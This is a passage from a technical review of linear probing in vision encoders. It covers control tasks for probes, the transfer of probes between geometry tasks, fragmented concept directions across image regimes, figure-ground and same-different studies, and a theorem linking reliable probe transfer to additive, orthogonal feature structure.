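For a target set of 50 "yes" and 50 "no" images, about 5% of sets of random scores would give an AUROC above 0.60. The AUROCs of arbitrary probes can be spread much more widely. If the two groups of images differ along a direction in which the features vary a lot, even an arbitrary probe will tend to separate them, giving higher scores to either the "yes" or the "no" images.

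With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, which is slightly too large for the strict correction for 56 cells, where p must be below 0.0009. The experimenter can avoid this problem by recording the highest of the 56 scores in each shuffle and comparing the real scores with these maximums.

However, shuffling cannot expose a drawing artefact, because it breaks the link between the labels and both the amount of ink and the geometry.

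#### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also testing probes on a control task with random labels. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech from a language model's features. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had the same random label wherever it occurred, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's slightly higher accuracy on the real task was therefore poor evidence that the features contained more information about grammar. Training on fewer examples could raise selectivity without much loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

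A control task for the geometry probes could assign a random answer to each of the 1,681 positions that point A can occupy. With 10,000 training images, each position would occur about six times.

A probe could memorise its training images in at least one of the eight tasks. In the point-symmetry task, P can lie at any of 1,640 grid points off the line y = x, and its position determines that of its mirror image Q. If the program draws 5,000 "yes" training images at random, they will include about 95% of the possible ones, so new test images would mostly repeat figures from training. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn about the same problem in brain research, where a classifier may recognise the particular cats and dogs it was trained on and so must be tested on different animals. Memorising the source images would inflate a probe's accuracy on its own task but would not normally help on a different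 one.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike real language because they give each word a fixed label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best model for such a task simply memorises the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts a property by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.48% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The measure attributes success on random labels to the probe alone, although the features also contribute by identifying the words.

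A more useful control keeps the suspected cue and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models. Its probes predict whether an internal state from the model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

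The same method would control for the amount of ink in the geometry images. The experimenter would sort the images into groups with equal amounts of ink and shuffle the labels within each group. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn any relation between ink and the answer, so any advantage of the probe trained on the real labels must come from something else.

### A version of the eight-task experiment that separates the explanations

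1. Draw matched images. Each "no" image is a "yes" image with one change that leaves the lengths of the lines the same. Corners need not lie on a grid, and apart from the two symmetry tasks, which have a fixed axis, every finished figure gets a random rotation.

| Task | Change that turns "yes" into "no" |
|---|---|
| Parallel, perpendicular | Turn CD about its midpoint until the lines meet at 20 to 70 degrees |
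| Collinearity | Bend the line at B by 20 to 70 degrees |
| Right angle | Open or close the angle at B by 20 to 70 degrees |
| Diameter | Shift AB sideways, or slide it along its own line |
| Semicircle | Choose another triangle in the same circle with the same total side length |
| Shape symmetry | Tilt the polygon |
| Point symmetry | Turn PQ about its midpoint |

Some cues cannot be removed this way. For instance, a bent line is more compact than a straight one with arms of the same length. But the experimenter can vary the size of the figures so much that compactness becomes nearly useless as a clue.

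2. Write down the predictions before training any probe. They follow from the geometry and from what the probe is supposed to detect:

| Source → target | If the probe responds to | Predicted AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel → perpendicular | Regularity in general | Near 1 |
| Parallel → perpendicular | The size of the angle between the lines | Near 0 |
| Parallel → perpendicular | Parallel lines only | Near 0.5 |
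| Collinearity → diameter, AB shifted sideways | Three points on one line | Near 1 |
| Collinearity → diameter, AB slid along its own line | Three points on one line | Near 0.5 |
| Right angle → semicircle, and the reverse | Right angles | Near 1 |
| Shape symmetry → diameter | Symmetry about the vertical axis | Near 0.5 |

Accuracy would be 50% in both the second and third rows, so distinguishing those two cases requires a score that doesn't depend on a threshold.

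3. Freeze the encoder and choose a probe whose weights the data determine. Averaging the patch tokens gives 768 features, far fewer than the 10,000 training images. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights then has a single best solution, and the experimenter trains until the probe reaches it. The random starting weights no longer matter.

4. Train the same kind of probe on other features: the raw pixels, the tallies of ink and line direction, and the output of several untrained copies of the encoder, whose random weights still preserve much of the image.

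5. Test each probe on 2,000 images per task and report the AUROC, separately for full images, dot images and each kind of "no" image. Near 0.5, the standard error of an AUROC on N balanced images is about 1/√(3N), which is 0.013 for 2,000 images and 0.058 for 100.

6. Repeat the training with ten new sets of images. Compute intervals by resampling the matched pairs and the training sets, and use 1,000 label shuffles to correct for the number of cells.

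The experimenter would first exclude probes that score poorly on their own task. If probes trained on the pixels or the tallies transferred as well as those trained on the encoder's features, the drawings would still contain a cue, and the experimenter would have to match them more closely. If probes trained on the untrained encoders' features transferred as well as those trained on the trained encoder's, the tasks might still share a direction, but training would not have produced it.

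Some of the successful transfers reported in the benchmark might disappear with matched images. The transfer from shape symmetry to diameter, which scored 79%, is a likely example because no theorem connects the two properties. If that score fell to 50% while both probes still worked on their own tasks, the original transfer probably came from how the images were drawn.

An AUROC near 1 for a probe trained on the parallel task and tested on the perpendicular task would support premise 2, but the shared direction would represent regularity rather than angle. A score near 0 would be better evidence for shared geometry, since it would mean that both tasks depend on the angle between the lines, with "yes" at opposite ends of the range. A score near 0.5 would leave open whether the encoder uses the same measurements for both tasks, as in the example with slopes.

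Premise 3 would have its strongest support if probes transferred between right angles and semicircles in both directions, on full images and on dots, while the pixel, tally and untrained-encoder controls all failed. We would expect this transfer from Thales' theorem but not from ink, slope or memorisation.

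## The same concept in unrelated kinds of image

When a probe moves between two geometry tasks, both the question and the kind of image change, so either could cause the probe to fail. Sonthalia and colleagues kept the concept fixed and changed only the kind of image. They studied ten changes in a concept's value, such as from two to three, young to old, or clean to dirty, each in two to ten kinds of image. The change from two to three appeared in handwritten digits, raised fingers, flat dots and rendered spheres, and the change from clean to dirty appeared in photographs of carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms.

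Their 46 encoders were trained in different ways. Supervised encoders learn to predict a label for each photograph. SigLIP models, like CLIP, learn from captioned pictures. Others learn from pictures alone, such as masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn to fill in hidden patches.

### Measuring direction within and across regimes

The ideal test would compare two images that differ only in the concept, but any handwritten "2" and "3" also differ in slant and stroke width. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore built approximate pairs. Within each regime, they took equally many images of each value, such as 100 twos and 100 threes, and matched each two with a different three to minimize the total distance between partners in feature space. They assumed that images with similar features are also similar in slant, stroke width and other such properties.

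Each pair gives a difference dₖ, the features of the three minus the features of the two. Let v be the average of these differences in the source regime, v₋ₖ the same average without pair k, and d′ₖ a difference in the target regime. Then

within-regime consistency = average over k of cos(dₖ, v₋ₖ)

cross-regime consistency = average over k of cos(d′ₖ, v)

Leaving out pair k ensures that no pair is compared with itself.

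The choice of which images to pair does not change v. Every image belongs to exactly one pair, so v always equals the average three minus the average two, which is the concept direction from the definition of alignment. Matching only makes the individual differences less noisy, which raises their cosines.

As a baseline, the researchers used random pairs of images from all regimes instead of the pairs under test. They counted a consistency as significant if it exceeded this baseline in a one-sided t-test, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of regime pairs.

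### Fragmented linearity

Within regimes, 99.1% of 2,530 tests were significant. Across regimes, only 52.2% of 13,984 were. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern fragmented linearity: an encoder has a consistent direction for a concept inside each regime, but the directions of different regimes do not match. The share of significant cross-regime tests varied greatly between concepts:

| Step | Significant across regimes |
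|---|---|
| Dog → horse | 99.3% |
| Young → old | 94.6% |
| Foggy → sunny | 85.5% |
| Ancient → modern | 81.7% |
| Bright → dark | 77.2% |
| Ripe → unripe | 68.5% |
| Clean → dirty | 51.8% |
| Two → three | 46.9% |
| Cooked → raw | 44.7% |
| Dry → wet | 18.3% |

Sonthalia and colleagues' explanation is that dogs and horses keep their shapes in photographs and sketches, and wrinkles indicate age on both faces and hands. A wet street and a wet dog have less in common. The regimes for numbers and cleanliness differ in subject matter, so a direction that works for all of them cannot rely on a single visual cue.

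The 99.1% is not surprising, because a significant result within a regime requires little more than a difference in the two groups' average features, which almost any visible difference between them will cause. The 52.2% counts every regime pair equally, so concepts with more regimes have more influence on it. A concept with ten regimes has 90 ordered pairs, while one with two regimes has two. Averaging over the ten concepts instead gives 67%.

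The results varied as much between encoders as between concepts. For the step from two to three, a supervised vision transformer failed the test in 8 of 12 regime pairs, while a CLIP model failed in none. For cleanliness, the supervised model failed in 11 of 12 pairs and CLIP failed in one.

### How closely the directions line up

A significant cosine can be tiny. The supervised transformer's four successes on numbers had cosines of only 0.03 to 0.05, and CLIP's twelve had cosines of 0.08 to 0.29. These figures understate the alignment between regimes. A single difference dₖ contains the change from two to three and everything else that distinguishes the two images, so its cosine with the correct direction would still be well below 1. Even within a regime, CLIP's cosines were 0.51 to 0.74.

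Dividing by the target's within-regime value removes most of this dilution:

alignment ≈ cross-regime consistency / within-regime consistency of the target

This holds if the incidental part of each difference is unrelated to the source direction. The alignment of two directions is the same in either order, so the published numbers can be used to check this. For dots and spheres in CLIP, the estimate is 0.29/0.72 = 0.40 in one order and 0.21/0.51 = 0.41 in the other. The estimates for the other five pairs of regimes agree equally well.

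The next table contains the results of this calculation for one encoder of each type. A dash means that neither order was significant. The supervised values for dots with spheres and dots with digits each come from only one order.

| Two → three in | Supervised | MAE | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and spheres | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Dots and fingers | 0.06 | – | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
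| Dots and digits | 0.06 | – | – | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Fingers and spheres | – | – | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Fingers and digits | – | – | – | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Spheres and digits | – | – | – | 0.24 | 0.41 |

So even CLIP, which failed no tests, does not have a single direction for "three". Its directions for different regimes are about 66 to 81 degrees apart. If the target averages are four standard deviations apart, the error formula gives a transfer accuracy of 76% for an alignment of 0.35 and 55% for an alignment of 0.06.

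Dots and spheres are the best-aligned pair in all five encoders, and the only aligned pair in the masked autoencoder. They are also the pair whose alignment could reflect the area covered by objects rather than their number. Alignment between fingers and digits is better evidence of an abstract "three", since a written 3 does not show three objects, but it is detectable only in CLIP and SigLIP. Both learned from captions, where the same word can accompany either kind of picture, though nobody has tested whether that explains the alignment.

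A result can also be nonsignificant when the alignment is substantial. For cleanliness, the masked autoencoder's direction for carpets had a cosine of 0.38 with the differences for kitchens, which implies an alignment of 0.55. The cosine in the reverse order should then be about 0.2, but it was not significant, although a cosine of only 0.03 was significant for the supervised model. The cleanliness tests used 30 images of each value, compared with 100 for numbers. Between kitchens and rooms, the autoencoder had an alignment of about 0.88, compared with 0.4 for CLIP, even though it was trained without text. It therefore comes much closer than CLIP to representing cleanliness in kitchens and rooms with a single direction, although counting significant pairs would rank CLIP higher on cleanliness.

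#### Local consistency and transferred probes

Encoders with higher within-regime consistency also tended to have higher cross-regime consistency. Sonthalia and colleagues measured this relationship with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings of the encoders agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. τ was positive for all ten concepts, from 0.38 for ripeness to 0.89 for dogs and horses. They suggest that stronger structure within a regime tends to accompany abstract directions that hold in every regime, but they don't claim that one causes the other.

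Part of this correlation is built into the measures. If cross-regime consistency is roughly alignment times within-regime consistency, an encoder with less incidental variation between images will score higher on both, even if its alignment is no better. But for numbers, alignment also seems to rise with within-regime consistency. Average within-regime consistency is 0.50 for the supervised model, 0.66 for CLIP and 0.74 for SigLIP, and alignment increases in the same order.

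The researchers also used each regime's direction as a transferred probe. They set the threshold by averaging the features of ten labelled target images, five of each value. This makes the test easier than applying a probe unchanged, but it mostly avoids misplaced thresholds. Probe accuracy increased with average cross-regime consistency (τ = 0.77 for numbers, 0.66 for cleanliness and 0.53 for foggy and sunny scenes).

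#### Number in vision-language models

A model could count well even if it represented number differently in each kind of image, because a separate readout for each kind would be enough. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can read number from early layers of the vision encoder in both stronger and weaker vision-language models, and that the two groups diverge mainly in the later layers of the language model.

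*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) tests the whole model instead. In one version, the model sees three red squares and three blue triangles, then chooses between three green circles, which match in number, and five red squares, which repeat the earlier objects. The share of choices that matched in number rose by 46, 30 and 73 percentage points from the smallest to the largest model in each of three open families. The larger models treated number as common to pictures with different shapes and colours, although this is a much smaller change than from fingers to digits.

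### Figure and ground

The distinction between an object (the figure) and what lies behind it (the ground) also appears in very different pictures. People tend to see a region as figure if it is surrounded by another region, bulges outward, is symmetric, or has parallel edges. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests whether the same cues shift patch representations along an encoder's figure direction.

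The researchers took 25 vision transformers and trained linear probes on photographs with one main object. Each probe received the features of a single patch and classified it as figure or ground. The researchers trained a probe at every layer, kept the one that did best on held-out photographs, and applied it unchanged to several artificial displays:

- the same photographs with each region refilled with a random texture or colour
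- a random shape surrounded by background, often away from the centre
- two regions separated by a curve, so that one is convex
- four columns with wavy edges, some of them mirror-symmetric
- a winding stripe of constant width

Photographers usually put the object near the middle, so a probe could do well using position alone. The researchers therefore also scored simple rules, such as choosing a region by its area or its distance from the centre. They trained new probes directly on each type of display as well. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with medians newly calculated from the published scores.

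| Test pictures | Probes trained on photographs, median (range) | Probes trained on the display, median | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97 (96–98) | – | 92 |
| Random textures | 95 (86–99) | 99 | 94 |
| Surrounded shape | 95 (79–99) | 99 | 72 |
| Convex region | 63 (56–73) | 94 | 55 |
| Parallel stripe | 54 (50–65) | 86 | 63 |
| Symmetric columns | 51 (50–57) | 74 | 52 |

The probes transferred most clearly to the surrounded shapes. These had random outlines and random textures, so recognising the object could not help, and a rule based on area scored only 66%. A probe that gets 95% of patches right must therefore be using a direction that photographs and these displays share. Probes on randomly initialised copies of the encoders did much worse on photographs, so this information came from training. The test with random textures is less informative by itself, because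 a rule based on area does almost as well as the median probe.

The features contain information about symmetry that the figure probe, which was trained on photographs, does not use. With BEiT-3-L, one of the best encoders in the study, the figure probe scored 50% on the symmetry displays, while a probe trained on those displays scored 80%. Symmetry was therefore decodable, meaning that some weighted sum of the features separates the symmetric columns from the rest, but it did not transfer, because the weighted sum that finds objects in photographs does not separate them. An experimenter who saw only the 80% might conclude that the encoder uses symmetry to tell figure from ground, as people may do.

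This gap differs from the fragmentation of "three" because three fingers and a written 3 represent the same number, whereas nothing in a picture of four columns makes the symmetric ones the figure. The researchers chose that label because of how people are thought to see such displays, and even for people the effect is disputed. The low score therefore suggests that symmetry contributes little to the encoder's figure direction, not that the encoder has a separate concept of figure for symmetric shapes.

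The size of the gap also depends on the method. The researchers chose the layer using photographs, and in some encoders later layers responded more strongly to convexity and parallel edges. They also kept the threshold set on photographs and did not report an AUROC. The probes often made confident errors on the symmetry displays, with an average log loss of 1.2 to 2.4, whereas predicting 50% for every patch would give 0.69. A shift in the features could cause some of those errors.

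In early layers, probes did better than chance on photographs but only around chance on the artificial displays. Their success on photographs apparently came from features that merely tend to accompany objects. Encoders trained for object recognition were the weakest group on random textures, though DeiT-III did much better than the others in that group.

*I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) studies continuity, the tendency to see a smooth contour as belonging to one object. The researchers trained probes to judge whether two patches belonged to the same blob or to identical blobs in different places. Their probe is not linear, because it multiplies the features of the two patches together. It did worse when the patches were scrambled so that the outline was broken, but stayed far above chance, so other cues such as proximity also helped. The researchers then looked for attention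 heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens, that respond to an unbroken contour. The heads' scores on blobs, open curves and natural objects had an average correlation of 0.66. The evidence for a shared mechanism is that the same heads tend to respond in all three kinds of image, which does not require their output to have the same direction in each.

### Same or different

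Objects of any kind can be the same or different, so judging sameness became the standard test of abstraction in vision models long before the 2026 studies. Convolutional networks, which predate vision transformers, could often memorise training pairs without learning to judge whether new shapes were the same.

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, used four kinds of object: closed squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of objects. They fine-tuned a CLIP transformer on one kind and tested it on all four. They also trained linear probes on the frozen encoder. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the frozen probe and then of the fine-tuned model, in per cent:

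| Source ↓ / Target → | Squiggles | Characters | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 82 / 100 | 51 / 98 | 56 / 99 | 53 / 97 |
| Characters | 50 / 55 | 94 / 99 | 53 / 100 | 59 / 91 |
| Shapes | 50 / 50 | 50 / 55 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
| Photographs | 50 / 50 | 50 / 68 | 71 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Probes on the frozen encoder scored 82% to 100% on new objects of the kind they were trained on, so the encoder represented the relevant information. But apart from shapes and photographs, transfer to other kinds was close to chance. Fine-tuning on squiggles produced a model that worked on every kind of image, although one of the five training runs generalized much less well.

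Fine-tuning on photographs did not help with squiggles, probably because the model could learn the photograph task without comparing outlines. After fine-tuning on coloured shapes, the CLIP transformer answered "same" for 89% of pairs that matched in colour and texture but differed in shape. The figure was 2% after fine-tuning on plain grey versions. Squiggles have no colour or texture to compare, so the model has to learn a rule about shape, which also works for photographs.

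Some of the failures were due to a poorly placed decision threshold. The model fine-tuned on characters had an accuracy of only 55% on squiggles, but its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.93. The models fine-tuned on shapes and photographs had AUROCs of only 0.62 and 0.63 on squiggles, so the threshold doesn't explain most of their failure. Tartaglini and colleagues did not report AUROCs for the frozen probes, many of which scored exactly 50.0%, the same as a probe that always gives one answer.

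The concept that transferred was also slightly different from the labeled one. On characters, the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on squiggles fell from 98% to 52% when the "different" pairs were mirror images, because the model classified almost every pair as "same". Any direction the regimes shared therefore represented something like "similar enough, ignoring reflection". Tests that used only unrelated objects as "different" pairs could not have revealed this tolerance of reflection.

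#### Probing the relation

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied the internal processing of fine-tuned models. In their harder task, each image contained two pairs of objects, and the model had to judge whether both pairs showed the same relation. A pair of red stars and a pair of blue circles would match, because each pair is "same". In CLIP, early layers mostly exchanged information within each object, and later layers exchanged it between objects.

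A linear probe could read whether a pair was "same" or "different" almost perfectly from about layer 5 of 12. At that layer, adding the probe's "different" direction to the representation of a "same" pair reliably made the model treat it as different. So one direction for each answer worked for pairs with many combinations of shape and colour. But the comparison was only partly abstract. The model could often still compare the objects when the researchers replaced an object's colour or shape information with sums of real values, but not when they replaced it with random values.

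All of these objects were small coloured shapes on a white background. On the simpler task of comparing two objects, fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 models both scored over 99% on new images of this kind. On realistic renderings of objects on a table, CLIP scored 94% and DINOv2 48%. A learned relation can therefore generalize across every shape and colour in a dataset and still fail on another kind of image.

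In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) trained small convolutional networks on ten kinds of shape at once. With ordinary training, the networks stayed at chance on most of them. They then trained the same architecture on the same images with meta-learning, which searches for starting weights from which a network can learn each kind of shape from a handful of examples. A six-layer network trained on nine kinds reached about 95% accuracy or more on the tenth in seven of the ten cases. The exceptions were arrows, lines and scrambled polygons. This is probably an easier test than applying a fixed probe, because the network adapts to four to ten examples before it answers. The architecture and images were the same, so the improvement must have come from the training method.

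### When regimes share a direction

Across these studies, a concept usually transfers when the same visible cue indicates it in every kind of image. Examples of such cues are wrinkles, the outline of a horse and a surrounding background. Transfer then shows that the encoder detects the cue in varied pictures, which is useful, but many people mean more than this by an abstract concept.

Where no such cue exists, sharing seems to depend on whether training encouraged the network to treat the regimes alike. A network that labels photographs can learn digits and fingers separately without performing any worse. Training on captions, or on a task that has the same answer for every kind of object, rewards a common representation. This fits Yang and colleagues' theory that feature alignment depends partly on alignment in the outputs a network learns to produce. The comparison between encoders can't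 show whether this explanation is right, because CLIP models also learned from far more images than most supervised ones, and the masked autoencoder aligned kitchens with rooms without any captions.

For geometry, the nearest equivalent is a change of drawing style. A right angle is the same relation whether the picture shows two line segments or only three dots, yet most of the frozen geometry probes failed when dots replaced the lines. Either CLIP represents these relations in separate directions for the two styles, or the probes need different thresholds for each style. Until someone measures the probes' AUROC on the dot images or how closely the two styles' directions align, a probe's success on drawn lines is evidence only about drawn lines, which isn't enough to support premise 3.

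## From a shared direction to a structured geometric representation

Suppose that two geometry tasks share a direction in feature space, and that this direction stands for a geometric property. Premise 4 is the further claim that such directions amount to a structured geometric representation. "Geometric" can refer to a representation's content or to its form, and an encoder can have either without the other. A representation has geometric content if it contains information about lines, angles or positions. It has geometric form if the features themselves are arranged in an orderly way, such as along a straight axis, in a grid or in a circle.

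### Geometric content and geometric form

If the features are the values of 100 pixels in a row, all black (0) except for one white dot (1), a linear probe can read the dot's position exactly by weighting each pixel by its place in the row. The features therefore have geometric content, but no single direction in feature space corresponds to moving right. Moving the dot from pixel 1 to pixel 2 changes the first two features, while moving it from pixel 7 to pixel 8 changes two others, so the two steps are at right angles. The features for a dot at pixel 1 are also as far from those for a dot at pixel 2 as from those for a dot at pixel 100.

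Position is just as easy to read from the pixels of more complicated pictures. Kutluozen and colleagues shrank drawings of people and animals to 32 by 32 pixels, and a linear readout of the raw pixels predicted where the figures stood with an R² of 0.995. (R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a readout predicts. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.)

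Representations of words can form geometric patterns even when the words have nothing to do with lines or angles. For example, the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man", so these four words lie near the corners of a parallelogram.

Content and form occur together in an experiment on camera angles by Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*. Ding rendered a red and a blue sphere from many viewpoints, adjusting the camera so that the centres of both spheres stayed at the same two pixels. Perspective, shading and shadows still depended on the viewing direction α. For each of eight frozen models, Ding subtracted the blue sphere's features from the red sphere's, removed the average over each camera path, and fitted

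feature difference ≈ p cos α + q sin α

with the same two directions, p and q, for every scene. The features therefore trace a closed loop in a single plane as the camera circles the spheres. In PixArt-α, an image generator, this simple formula explained 71% of the variation in new scenes.

Ding also trained linear readouts of α and tested them on cameras well outside the training range. The average error was 6 to 8 degrees in seven of the eight models. A small neural network given only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows had been as accurate as the models within the training range, but its error rose to 63 degrees outside it. The models' features must therefore contain more information about viewpoint than those measurements do, or contain it in a form that extrapolates better.

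The accuracy of a readout was a poor predictor of the plane's strength, though. A masked autoencoder and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the most accurate readouts but relatively weak planes. Stable Diffusion 3 had the strongest plane but also the largest error outside the training range, 22 degrees. When Ding replaced the spheres with scanned household objects, each pair of objects had its own plane, much like the fragmented linearity that Sonthalia and colleagues found for number.

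### A theorem about reliable transfer

Uselis and colleagues provide the best support for premise 4. They prove that sufficiently reliable transfer is possible only if the features have an orderly form. Their theorem concerns k concepts with two values each, such as colour (red or blue) and shape (square or circle). Every combination occurs, and the encoder maps each combination to one point in feature space. An experimenter trains a linear readout for each concept on some of the combinations, using gradient descent and logistic loss.

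The theorem covers two rules for choosing the training combinations. Under one, any set with one more than half of all combinations is allowed. Under the other, a set consists of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With two concepts, both rules allow any three of the four combinations. The readouts must meet three conditions:

- Divisibility: every combination of answers has its own region of feature space.
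- Transferability: readouts trained on any allowed set classify all combinations correctly, including those they never saw.
- Stability: readouts trained on different allowed sets give the same probabilities for every image.

If all three hold, each combination's features are a sum of parts, one for each concept:

z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k

The step from one value of a concept to the other is also at right angles to the corresponding steps for all other concepts. Such a representation needs only 30 parts to build the features of all 1,000 combinations of three concepts with ten values each.

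#### Why it holds for two concepts

Call the four points red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. The proof shows that they must form a rectangle.

1. If a flat boundary can separate two groups of points, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually approaches the boundary with the widest margin. This boundary lies halfway between the closest points of the two groups and at right angles to the line that joins them. A group here includes the whole line segment between its members.

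2. Leave the blue circle out of training. The blue square is then the only blue example, so it lies exactly on the edge of the margin. Each of the four points is in this position when the other point of its colour is missing. By stability, the colour readout is the same every time, so both red points must have the same colour score, and so must both blue points. By the same argument, both squares have the same shape score, and so do both circles.

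3. Let d be the step straight across the margin from blue to red. With the blue circle missing, d leads from the blue square to the closest point on the segment between the red square and the red circle. No point on that segment is more "square" than the red square, so d cannot raise the shape score. With the red circle missing, going backwards along d from the red square leads to a point between the blue square and the blue circle. No point there is more "square" than the blue square, so d cannot lower the shape score either. It must leave the score unchanged, which means that d leads from the blue square exactly to the red square. The same reasoning shows that d leads from the blue circle to the red circle, so the four points form a parallelogram.

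4. The step d is at right angles to the colour boundary. The step from red square to red circle leaves the colour score unchanged, so it is parallel to that boundary. The two steps therefore meet at a right angle, and the parallelogram is a rectangle.

An invented example shows what goes wrong without the right angle:

| Arrangement | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
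| Rectangle | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Slanted | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (3, 4) | (7, 4) |

If a colour readout is trained on every combination except the red square, its boundary in the rectangle is where the first feature equals 2, and it correctly classifies the red square as red. In the slanted arrangement, the closest points of the two colours are the circles, so the boundary is where the first feature equals 5. The red square's first feature is 4, so the readout misclassifies it as blue.

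In the slanted arrangement, colour has exactly the same direction for squares and circles, so its alignment is 1. The readout still fails because changing the shape also moves a point along the colour direction. Encoder C had the same fault, since changing segments into triangles moved every image to one side of the probe's threshold. A shared direction therefore isn't enough for reliable transfer. The right angles in the theorem keep the threshold in the correct place.

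Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for the same training procedure. If the features are sums of parts at right angles to each other, readouts trained on any allowed set transfer to all combinations and agree with each other.

#### How close real encoders come

To test real encoders, Uselis and colleagues estimated the part for each concept value by averaging the features of all images with that value. They then measured how much of the variation in the features the sums of these parts explained (R²). For this measurement, they kept only the directions that linear probes for the concepts use, and rescaled the features so that all directions varied equally. Without rescaling, a few dominant directions can inflate R². In one constructed example, R² was 0.991 even though the features contained no information about one of the two concepts, and rescaling lowered it to 0.564.

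Models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families had R² scores between 0.4 and 0.6 on three sets of synthetic images, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an untrained encoder. The average cosine was about 0.54 between steps within the same concept and about 0.1 between steps of different concepts (0.32 in the untrained encoder). The trained encoders are therefore partway to the arrangement in the theorem, which would give an R² of 1 and a cosine of 0 between concepts.

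Encoders with higher R² also did better on new combinations when probes had trained on only 10% of all combinations. This fits the theorem, although a generally better encoder might score higher on both measures for other reasons.

### Why high cells in the geometry matrix are not enough

The transfers in the geometry matrix do not meet the theorem's conditions, and the problem is deeper than their imperfect scores.

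The theorem assumes that concepts can occur in every combination. But two lines are never both parallel and perpendicular, and a picture without a circle has no diameter. Uselis and colleagues also acknowledge that a list of concept values does not capture spatial relations between objects. Parallelism, perpendicularity and collinearity are all such relations.

In the theorem, a colour readout is always used to predict colour. In most cells of the geometry matrix, the probe is trained on one property and tested on another, so high transfer accuracy can be evidence against the arrangement in the theorem. On dot images, for example, the perpendicular probe usually classified parallel lines as perpendicular. This is evidence that the encoder does not separate the two properties as the theorem describes, at least along the probe's direction.

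The theorem is more relevant to pairs of tasks that test the same property in different pictures. Collinearity and diameter may be such a pair, with "on one line" as one concept and the presence of a circle as the other. But the conditions require success for every allowed training set, and transfer worked only from collinearity to diameter.

Even perfect accuracy in both directions would not be enough without stability. Uselis and colleagues construct an arrangement in which linear readouts classify every combination correctly but sums of parts explain only 53% of the variation. Each point can move within its region without changing any answer, so correct answers alone do not determine the arrangement. To check stability, an experimenter would have to train probes on different mixtures of tasks and compare their probabilities for the same images. The proof also relies on the boundary that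 gradient descent approaches after very long training, whereas the geometry probes trained for only 625 steps.

### Why random features can be easy to read

The theorem assumes very reliable transfer, whereas many claims about representations rest only on a probe that works on its own task. Kutluozen and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence of orderly structure, because a probe can work even on random features.

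Suppose that each feature is a wave-like function of the image,

fᵢ(x) = cos(aᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where x is the list of pixel values and nobody trains aᵢ or bᵢ, which are random numbers. A single wave is almost useless for finding, say, the height of a triangle. But a weighted sum of enough different waves can approximate any smooth function of the image, much as a sum of pure tones can approximate a complicated sound.

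A classical result makes this precise. For a single quantity, the average squared error of the best linear readout of d random features is expected to be at most

K²R² / d

where K limits the size of each feature and R measures how complicated the quantity is as a combination of waves. Doubling the number of features halves this limit. With enough features, the readout becomes as accurate as the experimenter likes, although the features were never trained to represent anything. The number required can be enormous if the quantity changes abruptly with small changes in the image.

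Real encoders have a limited number of features, so we need experiments to find out how much a probe can read from an untrained one. In an extreme case from outside vision, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compares linear probes on a trained molecule-design network with probes on an untrained copy, using 32,054 molecules. For every chemical property, the untrained copy's score was within 0.036 of the trained network's. For how drug-like a molecule is, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. The network's design and input already made the properties readable, so the probes showed almost nothing about what it had learned.

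Linear probes can also miss orderly structure. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe of language models that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes did.

### Three tests for a linear world model

Kutluozen and colleagues define a stricter standard, which they call a linear world model. Let z be the numbers that determine a picture, such as the positions of the objects in it. An encoder has a linear world model of z if its features are

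f = Wz + μ + ε

where W is a fixed matrix, μ is a constant, and ε is a remainder that is uncorrelated with z and varies little compared with Wz. In other words, most of the variation in the features must follow the chosen quantities along straight lines. An ordinary probe checks only whether z is somewhere in the features. They propose three further tests.

Reverse predictivity turns the probe around and predicts the features from z:

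R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − f̄‖²

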